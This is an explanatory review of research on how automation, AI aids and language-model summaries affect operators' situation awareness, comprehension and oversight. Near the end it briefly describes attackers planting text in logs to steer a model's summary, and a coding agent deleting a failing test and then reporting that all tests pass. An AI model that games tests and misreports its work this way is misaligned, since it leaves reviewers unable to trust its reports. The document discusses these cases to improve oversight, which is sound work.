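Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) therefore tested the lumberjack effect with professional operators in a full-scale nuclear control room simulator. Software guided the operators through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, in a manual version and three more automated ones. During the work, a valve failed to close. Operators with more automation handled the fault no worse and scored higher on a measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect is of little use to designers of complex systems.

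The most serious objection in Wickens and colleagues' reply was that the valve had failed while the software kept working. In the grid control room, a program that lists likely faults should help the engineer when a transformer fails, but the engineer is in trouble if the program lists the wrong transformer or stops working. The nuclear experiment shows that an aid can help experts with faults in the plant, but it does not show what happens when the aid itself fails.

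They also objected to the awareness measure, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference, and the operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of touch when more of the work was automated. None of this shows that experts suffer from the lumberjack effect, and Wickens and colleagues accept that its relevance to real work is unresolved. More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that simple experiments will ever allow reliable predictions about complex plants, because those plants differ from simple systems in kind.

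### Why people stop checking

An operator can take over only if she notices the failure. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people couldn't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. An alarm can alert the operator, but someone then has to notice if the alarm breaks. Having operators log readings doesn't solve the problem either, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

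Bainbridge's strongest argument about monitoring concerns people who have to check a computer's decisions. An employer installs a computer because it makes decisions better or faster than a person, then asks a person to check them. The person can't repeat the computer's calculations in the time available, so they can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. If the employer bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, the person's sense of what is acceptable may not be good enough either. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Checking is less hopeless when the person has information that the computer lacks, or when an answer is easier to check than to produce.

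In research on automation, complacency means monitoring a system too little because it has worked well so far, and automation bias means giving its advice too much weight relative to other evidence. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) links complacency to missing advice, as when an aid fails to flag a tumour, and automation bias to incorrect advice, as when it flags a harmless shadow. The study examined both at the first failure after a run of correct performance, when operators have had no reason to expect one.

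Limited attention helps explain why people miss problems that an aid fails to flag and accept its false alarms. To catch a tumour the aid has missed, a radiologist has to search the unmarked parts of the image, which takes time from her other work. To reject a false mark, she has to compare it with the image and think about what she sees. She may look at the evidence and still accept the mark, much as an operator can log a reading without noticing it.

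Checking an aid less often can be a sensible use of time. If a check takes one minute and the aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases, an operator finds about one error in every 17 hours of checking. That may be worthwhile if the error could kill someone, but she has other duties, and on almost every day the checks will seem unnecessary because she finds nothing wrong. Telling her to be more careful doesn't change this. It would help more to identify the cases where the aid is most likely to be wrong, so that she could check those and skip most of the others.

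### When automation improves awareness

Automation also frees attention, which some operators use to follow events more closely. *Effects of automation on situation awareness in controlling robot teams* (Sycara, 2011) reviews experiments in which people directed several robots searching for targets. When software planned the robots' paths, operators detected more targets and located them more accurately, but timing data suggested that they became slightly less aware of where the robots were and which way they faced. Automating image collection, however, made operators less accurate at locating targets.

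These results don't fit the boundary in the meta-analysis. By that boundary, automating path planning should be risky because it involves choosing what to do, while automating image collection should be safer because it is an early stage. A better explanation may be that steering robots took attention away from the search, whereas collecting the images helped operators understand where each picture came from. Sycara also suggests that operators may have changed their strategies, so freed attention may not fully explain the results.

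*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) found higher awareness and lower workload when a computer selected among the options in a simulated control task. But when the computer had also been carrying out the actions, people recovered less well after it failed. Good awareness while the automation is working therefore doesn't guarantee a good takeover. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe and colleagues) found that more automation lowered workload in a complex control task, even during disruptions, and that performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. This shows how people manage difficult conditions with automation, but not how they manage after it stops.

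Bainbridge described similar evidence in 1983. Pilots reported planning in less depth under autopilot when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was handling those conditions. They reported planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them from flying by hand. In another pair of experiments, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but performed better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator.

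Automating a task seems most likely to free attention and restore an operator's awareness when she was overloaded and the task hadn't been keeping her informed. A grid engineer whose software fills in switching forms gains time to study the network. If the software analyzes the network for her, she may have even more time, but when it fails she has to do the analysis from scratch and in a hurry.

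### Applying the argument to AI

Forty years after Bainbridge's paper, Endsley (2023) revisited it in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*. She argues that the original warnings still apply, and that AI adds new problems because it takes over mental tasks. People find it hard to understand an AI system, adapt to it, and judge how reliable it is. They often can't see its limits and biases, which may then bias their own decisions.

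Endsley's claim that AI was still not intelligent enough for many of its intended uses has held up less well than the others, given how far OpenAI's o1 later outscored physicians on treatment decisions. But more capable systems make Bainbridge's monitoring problem harder, because fewer people can recognize the errors and each one takes longer to find.

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until the plant is out of control. When an autopilot disconnects with a warning, the crew at least knows to take over. A language model that misdiagnoses a patient may explain the wrong diagnosis as fluently as a correct one, without any warning. The physician has to recognise the error from her own understanding of the patient, which may be weaker if the system took the history and listed the possible diagnoses. An update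 can also change the kinds of mistake the system makes, so that what she has learned about its weaknesses no longer helps her spot errors.

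## Do people who read automated summaries understand less?

People tend to understand less of a subject when they read an automated summary instead of the source, but they tend to understand more when they read a clearer version of a difficult text. The same language model can produce both. The effect depends on how the model changed the source and on what the reader would otherwise have read.

### What a summary does to information

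*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example from a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The trial's researchers concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Meta's language model LLaMA 3.3 summarized this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling these patients' blood sugar.

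The model kept the main result and left out the one about body mass index. It shortened "better than a placebo through 26 weeks" to "effective", so a physician who reads only the summary can't tell how long the trial lasted or what the researchers compared the drug with. It also removed uncertainty by calling the drug safe, which the conclusion did not do. Readers may also give the limits less weight if a summary puts the benefit first and the limits last.

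A physician who trusts a faulty summary of a trial will misunderstand the trial. But even an accurate summary can leave readers with a poor understanding of a subject, because the model has compared and combined the sources for them. Suppose three of five studies of a mammography aid found a benefit and two did not. A radiologist who reads all five has to work out why they disagree, and may notice that the two negative studies used older scanners. If she reads only that the evidence is mixed, she has a correct conclusion but can't tell whether it applies to her hospital.

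Better models could remove errors and omissions from summaries, but even a perfect summary would leave the reader with less to do. To test whether this alone reduces understanding, researchers have to give two groups the same facts in different forms.

### Overstated summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee asked ten language models for 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of them of abstracts from science and medical journals and the rest of full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described whole categories of people instead of the participants studied, if it used the present tense, or if it recommended an action. Of 100 original medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, the models produced these numbers from the same 100 abstracts:

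| Developer | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 2: 19 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 31; Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 34; GPT-4 Turbo: 50 | ChatGPT-4o: 65; ChatGPT-4.5: 41 |
| Meta | LLaMA 2: 51 | LLaMA 3.3: 89 |
| DeepSeek | – | DeepSeek: 46 |

Most of the newer models produced broad conclusions more often than their predecessors, although ChatGPT-4.5 did so less often than GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison is inexact because the researchers used most of the newer models through chat websites and the older models in the table through a programming interface. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because none of its versions differed significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts contained, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.064).

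Asking for accuracy made most models' summaries worse. With an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies, ChatGPT-4o's count rose from 65 to 80 and DeepSeek's from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Minimizing the randomness of the models' output helped considerably, but many chat websites don't let users change that setting.

The researchers also compared some of the models with specialists who summarise articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for physicians. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95 per cent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it, so if a third of the specialists' summaries had a broad conclusion, the ratio would imply that about 71 per cent of the models' summaries did, which is roughly twice as many, not five times. The specialists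 also set a high standard, since they write for other specialists and have little reason to exaggerate, whereas a university press office might have done worse.

These counts measure wording, and broad wording isn't always wrong. One trial found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of one kind of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" it. The change of tense would harm few readers. Whether a sentence misleads also depends on who reads it. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unquantified statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", and found that their interpretations differed.

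Peters and Chin-Yee tested their newest models in March 2025, and developers have since released several generations of successors, so readers can't apply the rates in the table to current systems. The rates do show that models can become more capable in general without becoming more careful about the scope of a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, but they did not test this explanation. A hospital could test its own system by repeating the exercise with 100 articles that its staff know well.

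### What happens when the facts stay the same

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun theorized that people who learn from a model's synthesis gain shallower knowledge than people who search the web, even if both see the same core facts. Their paper, *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants.

*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the main experiments. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for an imaginary friend. The two groups may have found different information. In the second experiment, 1,979 people typed one query each, and the researchers showed all of them the same prepared results, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third experiment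 kept the platform constant by comparing ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview.

Across these experiments, people who read summaries spent less time learning than those who searched the web, and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice, felt less ownership of it, and wrote shorter texts that were more alike. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 evaluators who did not know how the writers had learned found the advice based on summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

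In an account by New Mexico State University, where he teaches, Yun explains that search makes people pose queries, compare sources and synthesise them, whereas a model replaces this effort with a single summary. The second experiment narrows this explanation, because everyone typed just one query and the web group could not learn by refining its questions. The remaining difference was that its members had to move between pages and combine what they read.

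The measures do not show how much people knew. Someone who writes shorter advice may have learned less, or may have felt that the summary had already explained the matter well. People also use summaries to save time, and an experiment that gave both groups the same ten minutes might have a different result. Hedrih reports the direction of the differences but not their size. With about 990 people in each group, the second experiment could usually detect a difference as small as an eighth of a standard deviation, which would hardly matter in practice.

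Other research suggests the same, however. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, found that using language models instead of search engines reduced students' mental effort in a scientific inquiry, but also made the inquiry shallower. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes a compromise in which students use AI to clarify a problem and then a search engine to check the answer. Being able to check may not be enough, since Melumad and Yun found that the differences persisted when the summaries included live web links.

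### Strong readers and weak readers

In *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*, Etkin, Etkin and colleagues (2025) tested 195 people aged 18 to 22 on passages from the ACT, an American college admission test. Each person read one passage unaided and four others, each with a different GPT-4 tool, in random order. One tool replaced the passage with a summary. Two others kept the passage and added a chatbot, which either answered readers' questions or, in the "Socratic" version, asked them questions about the text. After each passage, participants answered ten multiple-choice questions without being able to look back.

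Etkin and colleagues divided the participants by their scores on the unaided passage. With the summary, strong readers' average score fell from 82.5 to 66.5 per cent, while weak readers' rose from 44.9 to 55.4 per cent. They conclude that AI tools help weaker readers and harm stronger ones.

This way of dividing people makes the conclusion doubtful. On a ten-question test, some participants get into the strong group through luck or because they know the topic, and some get into the weak group through bad luck. On a different passage, regression to the mean will therefore tend to lower the strong group's average and raise the weak group's, whatever tool they use.

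Participants given a question-and-answer chatbot could ignore it and just read the passage. The average score barely changed, from 68.8 per cent unaided to 68.2 per cent with the chatbot, but the strong group appeared to lose 7 points and the weak group to gain 11.

An average over all participants avoids the problem, and with the summary it fell from about 69 to 62 per cent. It also helps to group participants by college admission scores, which they had earned before the experiment:

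| Group | Original passage | Summary | Passage with Socratic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| High admission score | 76.5% | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Low admission score | 66.2% | 61.5% | 71.7% |
| No admission test | 62.1% | 56.8% | 70.2% |

All three groups scored lower with the summary, but only the high scorers' loss was statistically significant. Weaker readers probably gained nothing from summaries and may have lost a little. The data don't show that strong readers lose more, because a gap of about 4 points between groups this size could easily be due to chance. Both weaker groups did significantly better with the Socratic chatbot, which kept the whole passage in front of them and made them think about it.

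The experiment doesn't separate the effects of a faulty summary from those of passive reading. The test questions covered the full passage, so readers of the summary couldn't answer questions about details it omitted, however hard they thought. Etkin and colleagues attribute the strong readers' loss mainly to missing detail and nuance.

### Easier texts and personal summaries

People can also use a language model to make a text easier to read while aiming to keep all of its content. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, built such a system at Google from versions of the company's Gemini model. One model rewrote the text, and another split the original into single claims and checked whether the new version had lost or distorted any of them or added claims without a basis in the original. The researchers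 refined their instructions to the rewriting model over 824 rounds.

In a randomised experiment, 4,563 people read original texts, simplified versions, or both. The 31 excerpts came from fields such as medicine, law and finance, and nobody with an education in the subject took part. Readers of the originals answered 44.3 per cent of the questions correctly and readers of the simplified versions 48.2 per cent, a difference of 3.9 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). For biomedical articles, the difference was 14.6 points (8.7 to 20.6). Taking the text away before the questions lowered scores by up to about 9 points, but the advantage of simpler texts remained about the same.

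The gain is modest, since guessing alone would get 20 per cent right and readers still missed more than half the questions. Readers of simplified texts also felt more confident, even in several fields where their scores had not clearly risen. A text that feels easy may lead people to overestimate how much they have understood.

Reading Rockets' *AI and Reading Comprehension* is more sceptical about simplifying texts for schoolchildren. It argues that AI can lower a text's estimated grade level by shortening sentences and replacing words, but that these changes rarely improve comprehension. The large gain for biomedical articles doesn't contradict this. An adult who doesn't know a medical term may need an explanation, which a shorter sentence doesn't provide.

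Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, tested summaries that a model adapted to each reader. Fifty people without medical training read three expert-written summaries of Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on medical questions. For three other reviews, they asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions and then read a summary the model wrote in light of those questions. They understood more with the chatbot and personal summary than with the expert summaries, and rated the text more highly.

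Every participant read the expert summaries first, so practice may explain part of the gain, although the researchers found no steady improvement from one text to the next. The conversation also gave people extra time with the material. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work by Guo and colleagues, in which readers understood human-written summaries better than model-written ones even though they rated the two similarly. Asking questions may therefore have helped more than the model's writing, but the experiment didn't test the two separately. Personalisation increased the risk that a summary would contain invented facts or confirm a reader's mistaken beliefs.

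### Notes beside the source

*Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026) reports experiments in which people read whole documents of about 500 words each and used AI for notes in the margin. In one experiment, participants tried six ways of making notes, from summaries written entirely by the AI to notes that they wrote themselves and the AI commented on. Two hours later, they answered six questions on each document.

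Comprehension did not measurably change with how much of the note-taking the AI did. People felt more ownership of notes they had worked on, but generally preferred the faster methods. The documents were easy, written at the reading level of a 13- or 14-year-old, so readers may have understood them well enough without any notes. Six questions per document are also too few to rule out a moderate effect. Still, the result fits the idea that a summary harms comprehension less if people also read the source.

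Joshi and Vogel also describe an experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues, who tested high school students three days after they had studied a text. Some students only took notes, some only questioned a chatbot, and some took notes and could also question the chatbot. Both groups who took notes did better than the chatbot-only group, although students found using the chatbot alone more enjoyable and less effortful. Earlier research that Joshi and Vogel review suggests that the kind of note matters too, since students who wrote their own summaries or paraphrased a text did better on a test than those who copied from it. Readers who have a machine write their summaries lose this useful practice.

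### Recall, inference and later use

The experiments used quite different tests of understanding:

| Experiment | What researchers compared | Test | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melumad and Yun | Summary or web search | Writing advice on the topic | At once |
| Etkin and colleagues | Summary or original passage | Ten questions, text removed | At once |
| Guidroz and colleagues | Simplified or original text | Two questions per text | At once |
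| Chan and colleagues | Personal or expert summary | Questions on a review's purpose and results | At once |
| Joshi and Vogel | More or less AI in the notes | Six questions per document | Two hours later |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | Notes or chatbot alone | Comprehension test | Three days later |

Most of the tests ask for facts that a reader can recall or pick out from a list. People who read a good summary are likely to do well on these, because it highlights the main facts. Inference is harder to test. The ACT includes questions about themes, and Chan and colleagues deliberately included some questions that required more than recall, but the overall scores combine these with the recall questions.

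Melumad and Yun asked participants to use what they had learned, which may be why summaries look worse in their results than in the simplification study. But the participants still wrote about the topic they had just read about. A stricter test would present a problem that neither text covered. The radiologist in the earlier example might have to decide whether a study of the mammography aid applies to patients with dense breast tissue. If she had read the studies, she might remember who took part in them.

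Three days is also short compared with a career. Someone who reads summaries for years might get worse at reading original articles, or might use the time saved to read more of the important ones. Detecting a lasting effect would require a withdrawal test, in which long-term users and comparable non-users read unfamiliar articles without a summary.

### When a summary leaves people better informed

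Specialists who would otherwise read the source carefully probably understand less if they read only a summary. People who can't follow the original can understand more with a faithful simplified version, and a summary that answers their own questions may also help. A summary may be enough to decide whether an article is relevant, but it's a poor basis for explaining the evidence, giving advice or applying a result to an unusual patient. Operators who must act within minutes may have no time to read anything except the summary.

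Few people read everything they receive, so the alternative to a summary is often not reading at all. Participants in Etkin and colleagues' study averaged about 69 per cent correct after reading the passage and 62 per cent after reading the summary. Guessing among four options would give about 25 per cent. A person who reads a fraction *p* of her documents in full and ignores the rest would therefore average 69*p* + 25(1 − *p*) per cent. By this rough calculation, she would do better reading summaries of everything unless she read more than about 84 per cent of the documents in full. The threshold would be lower if she knew enough to do better than guessing, falling to about 76 per cent if she could get 40 per cent right without reading.

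By this measure, most busy professionals would know more on average if they read summaries of everything. But the average counts all documents equally, and people don't choose at random what to read. A physician who used to skip most articles and read closely the few that concerned her own patients may now read only the summaries, even of those few. She would know more on average but understand less of what she most needed to know.

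## How do automated summaries affect operators who must act on them?

A summary can inform an operator without preparing her to act. She has to respond to a situation that keeps changing, often after reading a few lines about events she didn't see. A grid engineer starting a shift needs to know what changed while she was away, how certain that information is and what may happen next. She also needs some idea of what the summary leaves out. Otherwise, when it doesn't mention a transformer, she can't tell whether the transformer is healthy or nobody checked it.

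### A handover that leaves out a weak sign

Suppose software condenses the 240 entries in a night engineer's log into eight lines for the engineer who takes over in the morning. The summary includes events such as a line out for maintenance and two breakers that opened in a thunderstorm and have since closed. Everything in it is correct, but it leaves out an entry from 2.40 a.m., when the oil in one transformer was four degrees warmer than expected for its load. The temperature was well below the alarm limit, and the night engineer took no action.

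At noon, the day engineer notices that the same transformer's cooling fans are drawing slightly less current than usual. The current is also within limits, so she ignores it. At two o'clock a nearby line fails, and she moves its load onto the transformer. The transformer's cooling has been failing since the night, and forty minutes later it overheats and disconnects automatically.

To see whether the missing entry mattered, suppose cooling is failing in one transformer in 500. On any shift, warm oil appears in 60 per cent of failing transformers and 2 per cent of healthy ones, and low fan current appears at the same rates. Either sign is therefore 30 times as likely in a failing transformer as in a healthy one. The odds of failure start at 1 to 499, and one sign raises them to 30 to 499, a probability of about 6 per cent. If the two signs occur independently among healthy transformers and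 among failing ones, both together raise the odds to 900 (30 × 30) to 499, a probability of about 64 per cent.

Each engineer saw only one sign, so neither had much reason to worry. Someone who knew of both would probably have had the fans checked or moved the load elsewhere. Warm oil on its own is 94 per cent likely to mean nothing, and this entry became important only because of a reading taken nine hours later, so software that ranks entries one at a time will tend to leave it out of a summary.

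The software could list every warm-oil reading separately. In a region with 200 transformers, about four healthy ones would show warm oil on a given night, adding four lines that the engineer could read in seconds. But if the software did this for 50 kinds of reading, the list would have about 200 lines, and she might as well read the original log.

### Does it help to highlight what matters?

Software has to pick out what matters in a set of reports before it can summarise them. Zaroukian, Caylor and colleagues (2020) at the US Army Research Laboratory tested something close to this step on its own in *Human Interaction with the Output of Information Extraction Systems*. Participants read 68 short sentences about an imaginary planned attack and chose from seven menus to indicate who would attack, what, where and when.

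In one experiment, 100 paid online workers each solved one scenario in plain text and another with automated markup, which labelled people, places and events and showed details when the reader pointed at them. A later experiment with 200 workers used handmade markup that the researchers intended to be ideal. They coloured every possible answer, such as every country name, and nothing else. Each participant worked with either plain or marked text. The researchers excluded those who spent less than two minutes on a scenario, which left 149.

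| | Automated markup: plain text | Automated markup: marked text | Ideal markup: plain text | Ideal markup: marked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median correct answers, of 7 | 5 | 4.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Median time, minutes | 6.19 | 6.83 | 5.73 | 6.38 |
| People who preferred this version | 66 | 30 | 35 | 89 |

Automated markup made people significantly slower and less accurate. They also reported a higher workload with it, and most preferred plain text. Ideal markup made no significant difference to accuracy, time or workload, but most people preferred it. People who trusted automation more were more likely to want the markup (correlation 0.39), but trust was almost unrelated to accuracy (0.06).

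*Evaluating Improvement in Situation Awareness and Decision-Making Through Automation* (Zaroukian, Caylor and colleagues, 2019), an earlier report on the ideal markup, shows that the preference for it came mainly from people who had used it. On a scale from 1 (plain text) to 21 (markup), their median rating was 20, compared with 11.5 among people who had worked with plain text. A survey of such a tool's users would show that they wanted to keep it, but not that they performed no better with it.

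One scenario in Zaroukian's (2019) *Automated information extraction to facilitate comprehension across text difficulty levels* suggests why even ideal markup didn't help. The reader must work out whether the target is an embassy, a visiting dignitary or a financial institution. The embassies and dignitaries are all under protection, and another sentence reports that the attackers prefer an unprotected target. The reader needs that sentence to conclude that the target is a financial institution, but it doesn't name a possible target, so under the researchers' rule it would have had no colour. Like the warm oil, it matters only in combination with other facts.

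The experiments had several weaknesses. The participants were not intelligence analysts. The researchers expected deducing the answers to take 20 minutes or more, but people typically spent about six, so many may have skimmed. Participants with ideal markup got a median of six out of seven answers right, which left little room for improvement. Because everyone had the full text, the experiments don't show whether markup would help an analyst decide which of 10,000 reports to open.

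### Automatic logs of what changed

Software may help more when it supplies facts that are no longer on the screen. In experiments funded by the US Office of Naval Research, people watched a map of a busy airspace for signs of a threat, such as an aircraft leaving its air lane, turning inbound or switching on its fire-control radar. The researchers interrupted them for 30 or 120 seconds, then tested whether they could find what had changed.

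*Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) reviews results showing that people who had only the map missed as many as 48 per cent of the significant changes that happened during interruptions, and 30 per cent of changes even when they watched in real time. To find a change without help, a person has to remember where each aircraft was and work out which symbol now represents it, which is difficult when many symbols look alike.

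The researchers designed a tool called CHEX (Change History EXplicit). It detects changes automatically and lists them in a table beside the map, with the aircraft's number, the time and a brief description. The operator can sort the table, for example to put the most critical changes first. When she selects a row, CHEX circles the aircraft on the map and highlights its other changes in the table. A similar tool could have helped the day engineer in the handover example. If it had logged both signs, selecting the low fan current would also have highlighted the warm oil.

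People took 29 per cent longer to find critical changes when software automatically marked the changed aircraft with red circles on the map than when they used CHEX. The circles cluttered the map and didn't show which change was most urgent or which came first.

St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005), in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, tested an instant replay that showed users, at high speed, what they had missed during an interruption. People did worse with the replay than with no tool, although the idea appeals to many users. They still had to spot the changes themselves, and the replay prolonged the interruption because they weren't watching the live map while it played.

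The best place to show changes depends on what the operator is doing. In a related experiment, people supervising a military mission received messages from team members. They did best when new messages appeared directly on the map and older ones stayed hidden until requested. St. John and Smallman suggest that extra clutter is worth accepting just after an interruption, when catching up is the main task, but may not be during normal monitoring.

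These results explain why a change log might succeed where markup failed. Readers of the marked-up sentences already had every fact but had trouble combining them. The people watching the airspace lacked a record of earlier changes, which CHEX gave them. But St. John and Smallman were evaluating their own design, and their review doesn't give the number of participants or the share of changes that people still missed with CHEX. The evidence that people detect changes poorly is therefore clearer than the evidence on how much a log helps.

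A log also contains only the changes that its rules detect. A rule that records any rise of three degrees within an hour will miss a transformer that warms by one degree an hour all night. An engineer who trusts the log may be less likely to notice the trend than one who reads the temperatures herself.

Barnett and Ross (2008), in *Automated Feedback and Situation Awareness in Net-Centric C3*, tested alerts on an Army battlefield map in two experiments. In the first, 18 people received pop-up text messages and sounds. In the second, 26 others did a harder task with alerts that included pictures. The alerts didn't improve situation awareness overall in either experiment, although people without military experience benefited from them in the first. People in the second experiment reported a significantly lower workload with the alerts on. Barnett and Ross suggest that users may have felt less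 responsible for spotting dangers themselves, which would be a problem whenever the system missed one.

### Displays that explain an agent's advice

An operator who supervises a robot or a software agent has to understand both the agent and its surroundings. Army researchers have tested displays with the agent's current status, the reasoning behind its actions, and projections of what will happen next. They modelled these three kinds of information on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

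In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students monitored a simulated robotic vehicle. One group saw only the vehicle's status, another saw its status and reasoning, and a third also saw its projections and their uncertainty. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they answered questions about the situation, but with an average of 15 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. Trust in the system rose during the experiment only in the group that saw status and reasoning without projections.

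Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, found a clearer effect on decisions. Sixty participants guided a convoy through a simulated city with help from an agent called RoboLeader. Over three half-hour missions, the agent suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Participants had enough information from map icons and a commander's messages to identify the wrong suggestions, but they also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions.

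One group received only the suggestions. Another also received a reason, such as a possible bomb on the road. A third received the reason and the age of the report behind it, for example one hour or six. The averages were:

| Agent's message | Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 | Right choices, of 18 | Trust rating (12 to 84) | Usability rating (8 to 56) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 14.1 | 58.6 | 46.8 |
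| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 15.7 | 54.4 | 40.8 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of report | 2.65 | 14.7 | 61.6 | 45.8 |

Giving a reason reduced over-reliance by about two-thirds, but adding the report's age undid most of that improvement. Both differences were statistically significant. The effect on right choices overall was smaller. Giving a reason led to more right choices, though the difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.053), and the drop after adding the report's age could easily be due to chance. All three groups did better than the 12 right choices they would have made by accepting every suggestion.

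Wright and colleagues conclude that the age of the report created ambiguity, which encouraged complacency. A participant who reads that a bomb report is four hours old knows that its age is relevant, but not how far to discount it. She may assume that the agent has already taken the age into account. A message that the commander had cleared the road two hours after the report might reduce complacency, because she would then know what the age implies. The experiment didn't test such a message, so it doesn't show that operators are better off not knowing a report's age.

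Participants gave the agent its lowest scores for trust and usability when they were best at catching its mistakes, so the ratings would have misled anyone choosing between the designs. Seeing the agent's reasons may have made participants more critical, but it did not measurably improve their understanding of the situation. The groups scored about the same on comprehension questions.

In a second experiment, participants could also see the hazards on the alternative route, and the agent explained how it had weighed each hazard. This time, giving reasons had little effect on over-reliance. Extra ambiguous information again seemed to encourage complacency, as participants performed worse and decided faster. Wright's (2016) dissertation on the same two experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, reports that people with more information about the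 routes rejected more of the agent's suggestions, whatever kind of message they received. Reasons may therefore help most when operators have little other information to check the advice against, as is often the case for someone who reads only a summary.

### From displays to language models

None of these experiments tested summaries written by a language model. A language model could do things the older tools couldn't, such as connect a low fan current with an entry from the previous night, but it could also invent a connection. The experiments can still suggest which mistakes to look for, although the mistakes differ between fields.

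A summary of a clinical record can hide a change by reporting only the latest value. Suppose a patient's creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, rises from 0.7 to 1.1 milligrams per decilitre in three days. Both values can be within the normal range, so a summary might correctly describe the latest result as normal. But a rise of more than 50% that quickly can be an early sign of kidney injury. A physician taking over the ward needs to see both values and their dates.

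For intelligence analysts, the source of the reports can matter more. Suppose an analyst thinks an attack has a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and that one informant's warning would triple the odds. Two independent warnings would raise them to 9 to 9, or 50 per cent. If both reports repeat the same informant, the odds rise only to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. A summary that mentions "two reports" without their origin could lead her to estimate the risk at twice what the evidence supports.

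Security monitoring resembles the naval task, since analysts have to find a few important changes among many trivial ones. A summary might group 300 login attempts as a routine burst of failures and leave out the one that succeeded. Unlike an electrical transformer, attackers can also try to make their activity look routine. They may be able to place text in the logs to influence the model's summary.

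People who review the work of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks, often rely on summaries written by the agent they are checking. An agent that misunderstood an instruction may repeat the mistake in its summary and describe the result as complete. A coding agent might delete a test that its program kept failing, then report that all tests pass. The report would be true, but it would omit the deletion, which is what the reviewer most needs to know. Separate software that lists changed and deleted files would show the deletion, much as CHEX records an aircraft's turn without relying on the operator's memory.

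In any of these fields, a good trial would measure understanding, time and users' opinions separately. Researchers could plant weak signs in realistic records, give some operators the summary and others the full record, and test whether each group noticed the signs and acted on them. Timing the handovers would show how much work the summary saved. A questionnaire would show whether people liked the summary, but the experiments with markup and with RoboLeader show that such opinions can reveal little about people's decisions.

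### Links, changes and stated uncertainty

The evidence is strongest for explicit lists of changes, though most of it comes from the group that designed CHEX. Giving reasons for a recommendation reduced over-reliance when operators had little other information. The evidence is weaker for links to sources and statements of uncertainty.

Links let an operator check what a summary contains, but they don't reveal what it omits. The day engineer could have followed all eight links in her summary, confirmed every line and still not have learned about the warm oil. CHEX linked each row to the map, but the comparisons with circles and replay tested the whole tool, so they don't show how much the links contributed. In Melumad and Yun's reading experiments, live web links didn't remove the disadvantages of summaries.

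Someone has to compare summaries with the full records to find omissions. If 5 per cent of summaries leave out something important, a person who checks 20 summaries has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one omission. Checking 60 raises the chance to about 95 per cent. These figures assume that the checker recognises every omission, which is hardest when the missing information is only a weak sign of a problem.

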